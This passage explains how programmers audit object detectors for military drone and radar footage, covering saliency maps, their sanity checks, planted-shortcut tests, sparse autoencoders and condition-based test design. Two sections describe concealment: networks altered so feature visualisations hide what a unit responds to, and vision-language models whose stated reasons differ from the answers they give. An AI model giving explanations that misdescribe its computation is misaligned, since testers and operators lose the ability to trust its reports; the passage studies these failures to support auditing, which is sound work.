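D-RISE needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can use it. The tester can also examine a miss by supplying the box that the detector should have drawn. In one photograph YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted the straps. For a missed truck, a similar result would suggest that the detector had picked up part of the truck and lost it later, perhaps in the clean-up step. If nothing stands out on the map, the training images may have contained too few trucks like it.

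### Following gradients back through the network

Grad-CAM computes slopes much as training does, but its slopes measure how the "truck" score changes with values inside the network, rather than how the error changes with the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps.

The program first takes the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer. These are a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For every number in feature map A_k it computes the slope of the truck score S, and it averages these slopes to get one weight for the whole map:

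α_k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A_k

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together, replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

heat = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the heat where their values are 3 and 1 is 1.5 − 0.2, or 1.3. Where their values are 1 and 4, the total is −0.3, which the method sets to zero, so the heat map doesn't show evidence against "truck".

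Grad-CAM needs only one run forward through the network and one partway back, so it takes thousands of times less computation than masking. But it requires access to the network's weights, and its maps are coarse. In a common network such as ResNet50, the last feature maps have one number for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a truck 20 pixels long falls inside one block, the map can't show whether the cab or the shadow mattered.

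Grad-CAM also has trouble with detectors. On YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues found that it highlighted every object of a similar type in the image, so a map for one truck in a convoy might highlight every truck. The hottest point fell inside the right box 52% of the time with Grad-CAM and 97% of the time with D-RISE. This measure assumes the detector relies on the object. If the detector relied on the road instead, a correct map would count as a miss.

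A fairer test removes the hottest pixels first and measures how much of the detection remains as more are removed. Lower scores are better. D-RISE scored 0.044, plain gradients (how steeply the detection score changes with each pixel) scored 0.046, and Grad-CAM scored 0.076. Plain gradients take little compute and nearly matched D-RISE on this test. D-RISE had a clearer lead, 0.56 to 0.46, in the opposite test, which adds the hottest pixels to an empty image and where higher scores are better.

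### The US defence tools

The free package xaitk-saliency makes heat maps by masking and includes RISE and D-RISE. The company Kitware wrote it with money from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. XAITK, the project that publishes the package, lists data scientists and developers as the intended users, so the package is meant more for programmers and testers than for operators on shift.

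*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the package, describes two hypothetical aircraft detectors with similar test results, one of which relies on wings and engines and the other on shadows. Heat maps might reveal the difference. The paper then compares two real detectors, TPH-YOLOv5 and CenterNet, trained on VisDrone, a public collection of about 10,000 drone images with more than 540,000 labelled boxes. TPH-YOLOv5 scored 30.8 and CenterNet 25.9 in mean average precision, a mark out of 100 that combines precision and recall over many thresholds and averages the result over the types of object.

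On sample images, TPH-YOLOv5 and CenterNet drew similar boxes but had different heat maps. For pedestrians, TPH-YOLOv5's maps were hottest at the head and feet, and CenterNet's at the torso. For cars, the side mirrors were hotter in TPH-YOLOv5's maps than in CenterNet's. All of these are parts of the object, so the comparison did not uncover a shortcut. It does suggest where each detector might fail. For example, grass tall enough to hide a pedestrian's feet but not the torso might affect TPH-YOLOv5 more than CenterNet.

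That remains a guess, because the evidence is a few example images, and Hu and colleagues do not report covering the feet to see whether TPH-YOLOv5 then missed the pedestrian. They also do not establish whether any measurable property of the maps predicts how well a detector will perform on new footage.

The tutorial's advice on colour is important for military video. The colour that fills the hidden areas can affect the result. If a detector looks for white objects on a dark background, black filling may change little, while white filling can imitate the target. Infrared video that shows heat as white has this problem. OpenTeams recommends filling with the average colour of the image collection. The colours of the finished map can also mislead, because red marks the highest values in that particular map, so even a map of pure noise will contain red.

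The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK, degrades images to measure how much accuracy a detector loses. One of its guides, which uses 26 VisDrone images, adds heat maps from xaitk-saliency. In its example, the heat stayed on a large object when the image was blurred, but moved to unrelated areas near the top when white speckle was added. The guide presents this as evidence that the speckle changed which features the detector relied on. However, it used only 150 masks per image, so some of the movement could be sampling error. The code also gets the colour that fills the masked areas wrong. It multiplies average colour values of about 95 by 255 and stores the results in 8 bits, so they wrap round to about 161 and the fill is much lighter than the average.

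### From a still to a clip

These tools work on single images, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko left video to future work. If the detector handles each frame separately, each frame needs its own map. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, and mapping them all at 70 seconds each would take almost six hours. It makes more sense to map a few frames, such as one where the score suddenly drops from 0.83 to 0.41 and the frames on either side.

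When only the tracker is keeping a box on the screen, the frame has no detection to explain. The tester can still give D-RISE the tracker's box to see what evidence the frame contains, but also has to go back to the last frame in which the detector found the object to explain why the box is there.

When a model takes several frames at once, hiding a truck in one frame of 16 may have little effect, since the other 15 still show it. The mask has to follow the truck while both the truck and the camera move. Drawing new masks for every frame would make the picture flicker, and the model might react to the flicker.

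Even if a heat map highlights a truck in every frame, it can't show whether the detection depended on the truck's shape or its motion. A tester can check this by replacing the clip with copies of a single frame. If the model still detects the truck, it didn't need the motion.

### Maps that barely change when the weights do

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in 2018. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. At each stage they made new maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

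Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This method follows the gradients back but discards negative values. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. A map of a bird made with either method has crisp outlines and looks like a good explanation, but a programmer couldn't use it to debug the network.

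The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. This method adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank and multiplies them by the pixel values. The maps still showed the bird after several stages, but which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it became random almost at once. Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, by a measure called structural similarity.

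In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, as if they explained the network's answer.

Some heat-map methods mostly trace edges. Even a single layer of random 3 by 3 filters responds differently at an edge than in a uniform area, so the edge shows up in the gradients. Some methods also multiply the gradients by the pixel values, which makes the image itself visible in the map, especially when the background is near zero, as it can be around a hot truck on cold ground in infrared video. The truck might therefore stand out in an integrated-gradients map whatever the detector had learned.

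Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the weight test on three detectors, using four gradient methods and 15 images. They scored how much random weights changed the maps. Each method scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation each scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients each scored 5.

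Guided backpropagation did well on one detector and badly on another. EfficientDet-D0 lacks the step that sets negative values to zero, and without that step guided backpropagation works like plain gradients. A programmer therefore has to test a method on the detector in question rather than rely on its general reputation. The verdicts are also partly a matter of judgement, since all the methods pass in the study's text but two of its captions describe Faster R-CNN's result as a failure.

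*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) is the best-argued defence of heat maps. It argues that the result of the weight test depends on the images used. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. In the study, each picture contained two objects, and the networks were trained on labels that depended on only one of them. The trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object, and a random network's maps looked different. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test.

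This is a fair point, and a busy drone frame is more like the two-object pictures than like a bird on a plain background. But it only supports using the maps to tell which of several objects mattered. It gives no reason to trust the detail within one object, such as whether the heat lies on a truck's cab or its cargo bed.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps can reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. They planted shortcuts in three image collections: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a small hospital tag on every image of one class, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They kept models that switched to predicting the class linked to the shortcut more than 85%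 of the time when the shortcut was added to other images. For comparison, they kept normal models that did so less than 10% of the time.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. SmoothGrad, one of the methods they tested, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

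| Method | Bone age: model uses the tag | Bone age: model ignores the tag | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: model ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. For the dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better when the model did not use the tag than when it did. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

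Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also examine only images without it. On these images, the shortcut model's maps were only weakly similar to the normal model's for three of the four methods, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer normally has only one model, so can't make this comparison, and the images contain no tag for the maps to highlight.

In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps of a model that relied on a shortcut gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Without explanations the median was 4.

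Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or masking here. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues got a better result with D-RISE. They put a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box in YOLOv3's training images, and when the dot later caused a false alarm, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for all detected hydrants also had a hot spot at that corner, which might have alerted someone who didn't know about the dots. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) likewise argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well methods do this.

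These results are reasonably consistent. A map can show a shortcut that occupies a definite place in the image, such as a dot or a patch of road, if the tester happens to choose images that contain it. A shortcut spread over the whole image is harder to detect this way. With the radar models, for example, a map could colour the grass red but not show that the models were using its brightness.

### A limit that holds for any network

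Some of the trouble with heat maps is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) deals with methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on a blank or average input. It is linear if, when two models are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the separate models. Integrated gradients and the usual methods built on Shapley values have both properties.

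Suppose two detectors each take one input, the brightness of a patch, which runs from 0 (black) to 200 and is 100 in the actual frame. Detector A's score rises steadily from 0.20 at brightness 0 to 0.80 at 100, and keeps rising. Detector B's score rises from 0.20 at 0 to 0.90 at 90, then falls to 0.80 at 100 and keeps falling. A complete method must give the patch a share of 0.60 in both cases, because both scores are 0.60 higher at 100 than at 0, even though making the patch slightly brighter would raise A's score and lower B's.

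The theorem generalises this example. If the family of models is flexible enough, then for any share and any behaviour near the actual image, some model has both. A tester who knows only the share can therefore do no better than guess whether a small change to the image would raise or lower the score.

Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE aren't complete in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Plain gradients would distinguish A from B, but they only describe very small changes. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it gives little indication of how often real detectors behave like B. In practice, the tester can answer the question without a map by brightening the patch and running the detector again.

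*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that methods that divide a score among individual inputs fail even on extremely simple functions when the inputs work together as a group. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 when both the wheels and the cargo bed of a truck are visible, and zero when either is missing. Splitting the credit gives each part 0.45, which suggests that covering the wheels with mud would halve the score, when it would actually reduce it to zero. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together. A programmer can do something similar by covering the parts one at a time and then both together.

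### Models of similar accuracy with different maps

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested how closely maps from different models agree. Their models predict how authentic people think AI-generated images look. They kept six pretrained networks unchanged and trained ten small add-on networks for each, with different random starts and different splits of 1,367 images.

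The Grad-CAM maps were very stable across the ten versions of each network, with an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Maps from different networks were much less similar. With a method that hides small patches around each pixel, the average correlation was near zero for every pair except two close relatives, VGG16 and VGG19, which reached 0.35. Even networks with similar accuracy could produce different maps, such as Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with people's ratings.

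Only the small add-on changed within each network, so the stability of the maps there is less impressive than it looks. Retraining an entire detector could well give more varied maps. Disagreement between networks doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because the networks may use different cues. The two VGG networks, for instance, tracked image quality and almost nothing specific to authenticity.

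In the same study, Re Depaolini and Hasson applied two masking methods to one combined model, and the resulting maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6. What the model's output depends on doesn't change with the masking method, so at least one set of maps was incomplete or distorted.

### Checking a map before relying on it

The programmer can start by making the same map twice with different random masks. If the hot areas move, the map needs more masks before it is worth interpreting.

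To test the maps, the programmer **replaces the weights in a copy of the detector with random numbers**, layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes new maps for a few dozen frames. Comparing these with the output of a plain edge detector also helps. If the maps hardly change, the method is useless for this detector. If they do change, that shows only that they depend on the weights in some way. D-RISE passes almost automatically, because a detector with random weights no longer finds the object. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses this check, and says that passing it suggests the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

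One test is to **plant a known shortcut**. The programmer adds a small mark to the training images of one type of vehicle, trains a copy of the detector on them and confirms that the mark alone can change the copy's output. On the same marked frames, the map for the copy should highlight the mark and the map for the original detector should not. Many testers would probably skip the check on the original detector, but the gradient methods failed that check in the dog experiment. The programmer should also repeat the test with a diffuse shortcut, such as a slight blur. A pass shows that the method can reveal that kind of shortcut when it is present in the image, but doesn't rule out other shortcuts in the detector.

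One way to test a heat map is to cover its hottest region, rerun the detector, and compare the result with covering other patches of the same size. If the score falls from 0.83 to 0.20 when the hot region is covered, but only to 0.75 for the other patches, the region mattered for that box in that frame. The result may depend on what fills the covered area, so it is worth trying several fills. In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain background for a balloon. The test also favours maps made by masking, because it repeats the operation that produced them. A map can pass even when the detection is wrong. If the detector has mistaken a bus for a truck, covering the bus will still remove the box.

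A programmer can **compare retrained copies** of the detector by training it several times from different random starts and mapping the same frames with each copy. If the maps agree, the cue probably comes from the training images and the network's design rather than from chance. It may still be a shortcut, because every copy learned from the same images. If the maps disagree, the programmer can repeat the deletion check on each copy. If each copy loses the detection only when its own hot region is covered, the copies rely on different parts of the frame, and a map of one is a poor guide to the others. For the same reason, a map made before a software update may not describe the updated detector.

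## Reading the features inside the model

A heat map may be hottest at a truck's wheels, but that doesn't show whether the network has learned to detect wheels or responds to any dark circle near the ground. A programmer who has the weights can investigate by recording the values inside the network while it processes thousands of images. The programmer usually examines a unit, which in many image networks means one of a layer's feature maps, to work out which pattern it responds to.

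### Matching units to visible things

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which automates this. It needs images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. A program runs the images through the network, marks where each unit's values are unusually high, and measures how much these areas overlap with the outlined ones, using the same ratio that trackers use for boxes. If a unit's high values cover 500 pixels, the outlined wheels cover 400, and 300 pixels are in both, the two areas together cover 600 pixels and the overlap is 300/600, or 0.5.

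Networks trained only to name scenes, such as streets and kitchens, also contained units that matched individual objects. But the original method counted any overlap above 0.04 as a match. If wheels covered 400 pixels in total, a unit with high values on 1,000 pixels could count as a wheel detector even if only 60 of those pixels were on wheels.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, also point out that the method can find only what somebody has outlined. If nobody has outlined glare on windscreens, a unit that responds to it gets no name or the wrong one.

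### A circuit for cars

A circuit is a set of connected units that together do one job. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described the best-known example, found in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. A unit in the middle of the network responds to cars. It gets much of its input from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights on these connections depend on position. Windows raise the car unit's value in the upper part of its field and lower it in the lower part, while wheels do the opposite.

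A programmer can therefore read the weights as a rough rule that a car has windows above and wheels below. The programmer can also use this rule to predict where the unit may fail. A drone directly overhead films a car's roof and hardly any of its wheels, so this unit should respond weakly. The programmer can test that prediction on real footage.

Most of the network is harder to read. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network stores more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern a combination of units. Ten units can represent only ten patterns if each pattern has its own unit, but 45 if each has its own pair. But if high values in units 1 and 2 stand for a truck, and high values in units 2 and 3 for a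 shed, a high value in unit 2 alone doesn't show whether the pattern is a truck or a shed.

### Pictures that can mislead

Programmers often try to identify the pattern a unit responds to by making a picture of it. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's value. The resulting image, called a feature visualisation, may show something like fur or wheels.

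Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how to make these pictures lie. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. The new units work roughly like this, with k a large number:

B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

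A = B + C

Someone can add units to a network so that one of them responds to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts in synthetic pictures. A program that generates a picture to raise that unit's response will therefore draw doughnuts. When Geirhos and colleagues made this kind of change to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. A tester who receives a detector from a contractor therefore can't rely on such pictures to reveal what the contractor wants to hide.

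Even when nobody has tampered with the network, the synthetic pictures are a poor guide to how it handles real images. Geirhos and colleagues compared the values that photographs of a class produced in an unaltered InceptionV1 with those produced by the synthetic picture for the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of values differed about as much as those from photographs of different classes, because the network processes the synthetic picture largely along a different path. They recommend using the pictures to form ideas, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images alongside them.

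### Splitting a layer into more features

Since about 2023, much of this research has moved from single units to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's values as a sum of a few features chosen from a much longer list. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier that names 70 families of aircraft in public photographs with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer divides each image into a grid of 7 by 7 places, with 768 numbers for each. The autoencoder turns these 768 numbers, x, into 8,192 feature values, z, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

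z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

average of (x − x̂)² + 0.01 × average of z

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most of the feature values to zero. Training requires no labels. Afterwards, a person looks at the 50 image patches with the highest value for a feature and names the feature.

Sharma found features for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, though none responded only to a single part. One feature responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. Calling it "landing gear" would be misleading if it doesn't respond to the landing gear of other aircraft.

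For eight hand-picked features, Sharma then tested whether the classifier depended on them:

| Change | Average fall in the right answer's raw score | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur the 3 by 3 places around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 by 3 places chosen at random | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Switch the feature off in the whole image | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch off a random feature in the whole image | 0.000 | 0% |

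The blurring result is weaker than it looks, because a block of nine places covers 18% of the grid and removes much more than the landing gear, while a random block may contain mostly sky. Switching the feature off is a more direct test, and it never changed the classifier's answer. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features. The list of features can therefore suggest what the classifier responds to without explaining any one of its answers.

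### Whether the features mean what their names say

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked features by editing images. They matched features to labelled attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast, then produced pairs of images of the same bird that differed in one attribute. The features for the new attribute should switch on and those for the old one should switch off. If the "spotted" features are on in 10% of images before the edit and 60% after it, while the "plain" features go from 70% to 40%, the score is the rise of 0.5 plus the fall of 0.3, or 0.8.

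Untrained autoencoders scored near zero, as they should. With one common type, longer lists of features matched the labels better but did worse on the edited pairs, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidental. All the types recovered less about the attributes than simple classifiers trained with labels on the same network's output, which means the output contained information that the autoencoders had not isolated. A programmer could run the same paired check with footage of a truck with and without a tarpaulin.

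Many papers rely on measures that take less work but are less trustworthy. In the same study, a popular score for whether each feature has a single meaning barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and image collection. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly updates the numbers for each patch using those for the others. The autoencoders reproduced 89–99% of the variation in the layer's values. The researchers then had a language model describe each feature and predict from the description where the feature would respond. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses never exceeded 0.44. This may be partly due to the method, because the language model saw only captions of the patches,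 not the images.

Features from autoencoders seem easier to read than single units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 of each in a small automated trial on the vision transformer DINOv3, and the features did clearly better, with a success rate of 74%. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied language models, found that autoencoders with partly random weights came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on one test. A good score on such a test is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's real features.

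### Larger models are not easier to read

A larger network has more units, so each one might respond to fewer patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. For each of 767 units, people saw nine images that made its value high and nine that made it low, then chose which of two new images would make it higher. They were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on any of the newer models than on InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet).

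Even the 80% figure overstated how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most extreme in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme ones, performance dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly, but not how it responded to others.

Colin and colleagues found a further flaw in the test. They replaced the high-value example images with ones from the middle of the range, which should have been useless. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. The transformer had seemed slightly harder to read than ResNet-50, but it was slightly easier when scores were measured from those baselines.

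Their own test avoids multiple choice. People study examples of a feature that an autoencoder has extracted, then click where they expect it to respond in a new image. A score of 50 is chance. A standard vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of the same size class scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. DINOv2 scored lowest, yet people in a companion test were most confident when describing its features, so a programmer can't judge an explanation by how confident people are in it.

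Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to have more readable features. Features that respond in a small, definite area were easier to read, and DINOv3's training encourages such features. The comparison covered only six models, so this result is worth following up but is not yet a sound basis for choosing which model to buy.

### Video models

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) traces how a 12-layer video transformer represents the outcome of an action, and notes that researchers have rarely tried this on video because movement makes it harder. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that ordinary sparse autoencoders find features with a single meaning in video models, but that these features don't stay consistent over time. Someone following "truck turning" through a clip may find one feature active in some frames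 and a different one in others. Variants that account for time improved action recognition by 3.9 percentage points over the models' raw features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) searches a model trained on unlabelled video for features that mark a change in an object. The paper still describes the internal organisation of such models as "poorly understood". The work on still images is more relevant to a detector that handles each frame separately.

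### Building a recogniser to be readable

A programmer can require a network to use features that already have a meaning, instead of interpreting the network after it is trained. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for radar images. At high frequencies, an object's radar echo is approximately the sum of echoes from a few points, called scattering centres. The echo from each centre depends on the shape of the part that reflects it. The number α describes how the echo's strength changes with frequency, and L gives the length of the reflecting part. When α is 1, a length of zero indicates a corner where three surfaces meet, and a positive length indicates an edge where two surfaces meet.

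The method fits scattering centres to each training image and sorts the centres into groups, usually six. It then trains the network so that its internal features split into parts that correspond to these groups. A final layer uses a weighted sum of the parts to name the vehicle, so a programmer can see how much each group counts towards the label "T-72".

On MSTAR, the radar collection whose backgrounds reveal the vehicle type, it scored 99.96% with about 220 training images per type and 80.70% with five. On a collection of satellite radar ship images it scored 85.14%, but the most common types dominate that average. It identified 99.8% of cargo ships, 31.4% of fishing boats and none of the ships labelled "general cargo". If each of the six types counts equally, the average is 66%.

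The explanation shows that a corner-shaped reflector contributed to the result, but not whether the corner belonged to a turret or a toolbox. An ordinary deep network still computes the features in a way the programmer can't read. Removing the six groups one after another leaves a remainder that has no physical name but still goes to the final layer. Wang and colleagues report small splitting errors but don't test whether the vehicle's background affects the result. The shapes also come from radar physics and have no direct equivalent in colour or infrared video.

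*DINO-QPM* (2026) builds a readable classifier for photographs on top of an existing vision transformer, using a small set of features that can each be located in the image. This approach may be more practical for video, because the programmer can keep a strong existing model and replace only the last stage. The features still have to pass the same tests as any others, since a feature with a clear location can still be a shortcut.

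### Models that give their reasons in words

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary language. An operator can ask why it classified a vehicle as a launcher and may get the reply that there is a raised rail on the back. But the model generates this reason word by word, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing ensures that the reason describes the computation that produced the answer.

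*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's final answer can differ from its stated reasoning. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people and identified 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from the smallest models and none tested a reason about an image, so operators can't use the figure to estimate how often a stated visual reason is false.

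A tester can check whether the raised rail was necessary to the model's answer by painting it out and running the model again. For comparison, the tester can instead paint out another patch of the same size. If the model still outputs "launcher" without the rail, the rail was not necessary, even if the model's explanation cited it.

A model's stated reason can also reflect how it reached its answer and still misdescribe the picture. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). Partly hidden objects also caused repeated problems. All of these difficulties are common in drone footage, although the exam did not include any such footage.

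To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues asked four versions of each question and required a model to answer every version correctly on all four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra met this standard on 90.2% of the visual questions, Gemini 4 Neon on 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 on 62.4%. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A longer explanation therefore does not show that the model has looked more carefully.

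A model's hedging is hard to use as a warning of error. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so an operator can't tell from these figures whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in general, because its questions were based on ones that some model had already got wrong. On some other visual tasks, the best models now beat people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which objects in real scenes were closer or further left, compared with 87.2% for people, though the model and the people answered different sets of questions. In simulated scenes, people were still ahead of all the standard models.

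### How much of a detector this explains

None of these studies explains a whole working detector. The car circuit covers only one unit and its main inputs. Sharma tested eight of 8,192 features in one layer of a classifier that receives aircraft already cropped from the photograph. Features that help a classifier name an aircraft don't explain how a detector finds one or places the box around it.

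The closest to a military demonstration is Wang and colleagues' research model, which identifies the army vehicles in MSTAR. None of the studies examined the features inside a detector from Maven or any other system in service, though a contractor could have done so without publishing the result. For now, these methods are most useful to a programmer for finding possible shortcuts to test in an audit. If a feature responds to dry ground whenever the detector reports a launcher, the programmer still has to change the ground in the image to find out whether the detector relies on it.

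## Testing a model before it is used in operations

A tester can film vehicles that carry GPS recorders, run the detector on the footage and compare its boxes with the recorded positions. Repeating the test in different conditions shows how many of the vehicles the detector finds in each. These counts are valid whatever cue the detector relies on, but they apply only to conditions like those tested.

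With most equipment, engineers use theory to fill the gaps between tests. If a radar detects a truck at 10 and at 20 kilometres, the physics of radio waves gives them good reason to expect it to work at 15. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, lists the lack of such a theory for learned models as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible. Small changes in the input can also change the output a lot, and every retraining changes the model. A detector that finds trucks 30 and 50 pixels long will usually find them at 40, and a tester can easily check this. It is much harder to infer from tests in a desert how the detector will perform in snow.

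### Choosing the conditions

For a detector of military trucks, a fairly short list of conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Why results may change | Values to film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude and zoom | Twice the distance at the same zoom halves the truck's length in pixels | 15, 30 and 60 pixels long |
| Viewing angle | A steep view shows the roof, a shallow one the wheels and doors | Steep, medium, shallow |
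| Sensor | Infrared shows heat instead of colour | Colour, infrared |
| Season | Snow, leaves, shadows and ground temperature differ | Four seasons |
| Terrain | Different objects resemble trucks | Desert, farmland, forest, town, mountains |
| Target variant | Length, cab and cargo bed differ | Six models |
| Concealment | Part of the outline disappears | None, trees, tarpaulin, netting |

These values give 8,640 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 4). Filming 300 trucks in each combination would take about 2.6 million trials.

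Combinatorial testing can reduce the number of combinations to test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) suggests it as one method for operational tests of AI systems. In the most common version, the tester picks combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Here that takes at least 30 combinations, because the six models and five terrains make 30 pairs, and usually only a few more. Such a test would include netting filmed in infrared, but it might not include netting filmed in infrared in winter, so it could miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

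### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a tester compares two versions of a detector on 1,000 vehicles, most of them filmed on clear days because clear days are easiest to schedule:

| Condition | Vehicles | Version A finds | Version B finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day, open ground | 700 | 679 (97%) | 700 (100%) |
| Haze | 150 | 138 (92%) | 138 (92%) |
| Dusk | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
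| Under netting | 50 | 10 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 917 (91.7%) | 928 (92.8%) |

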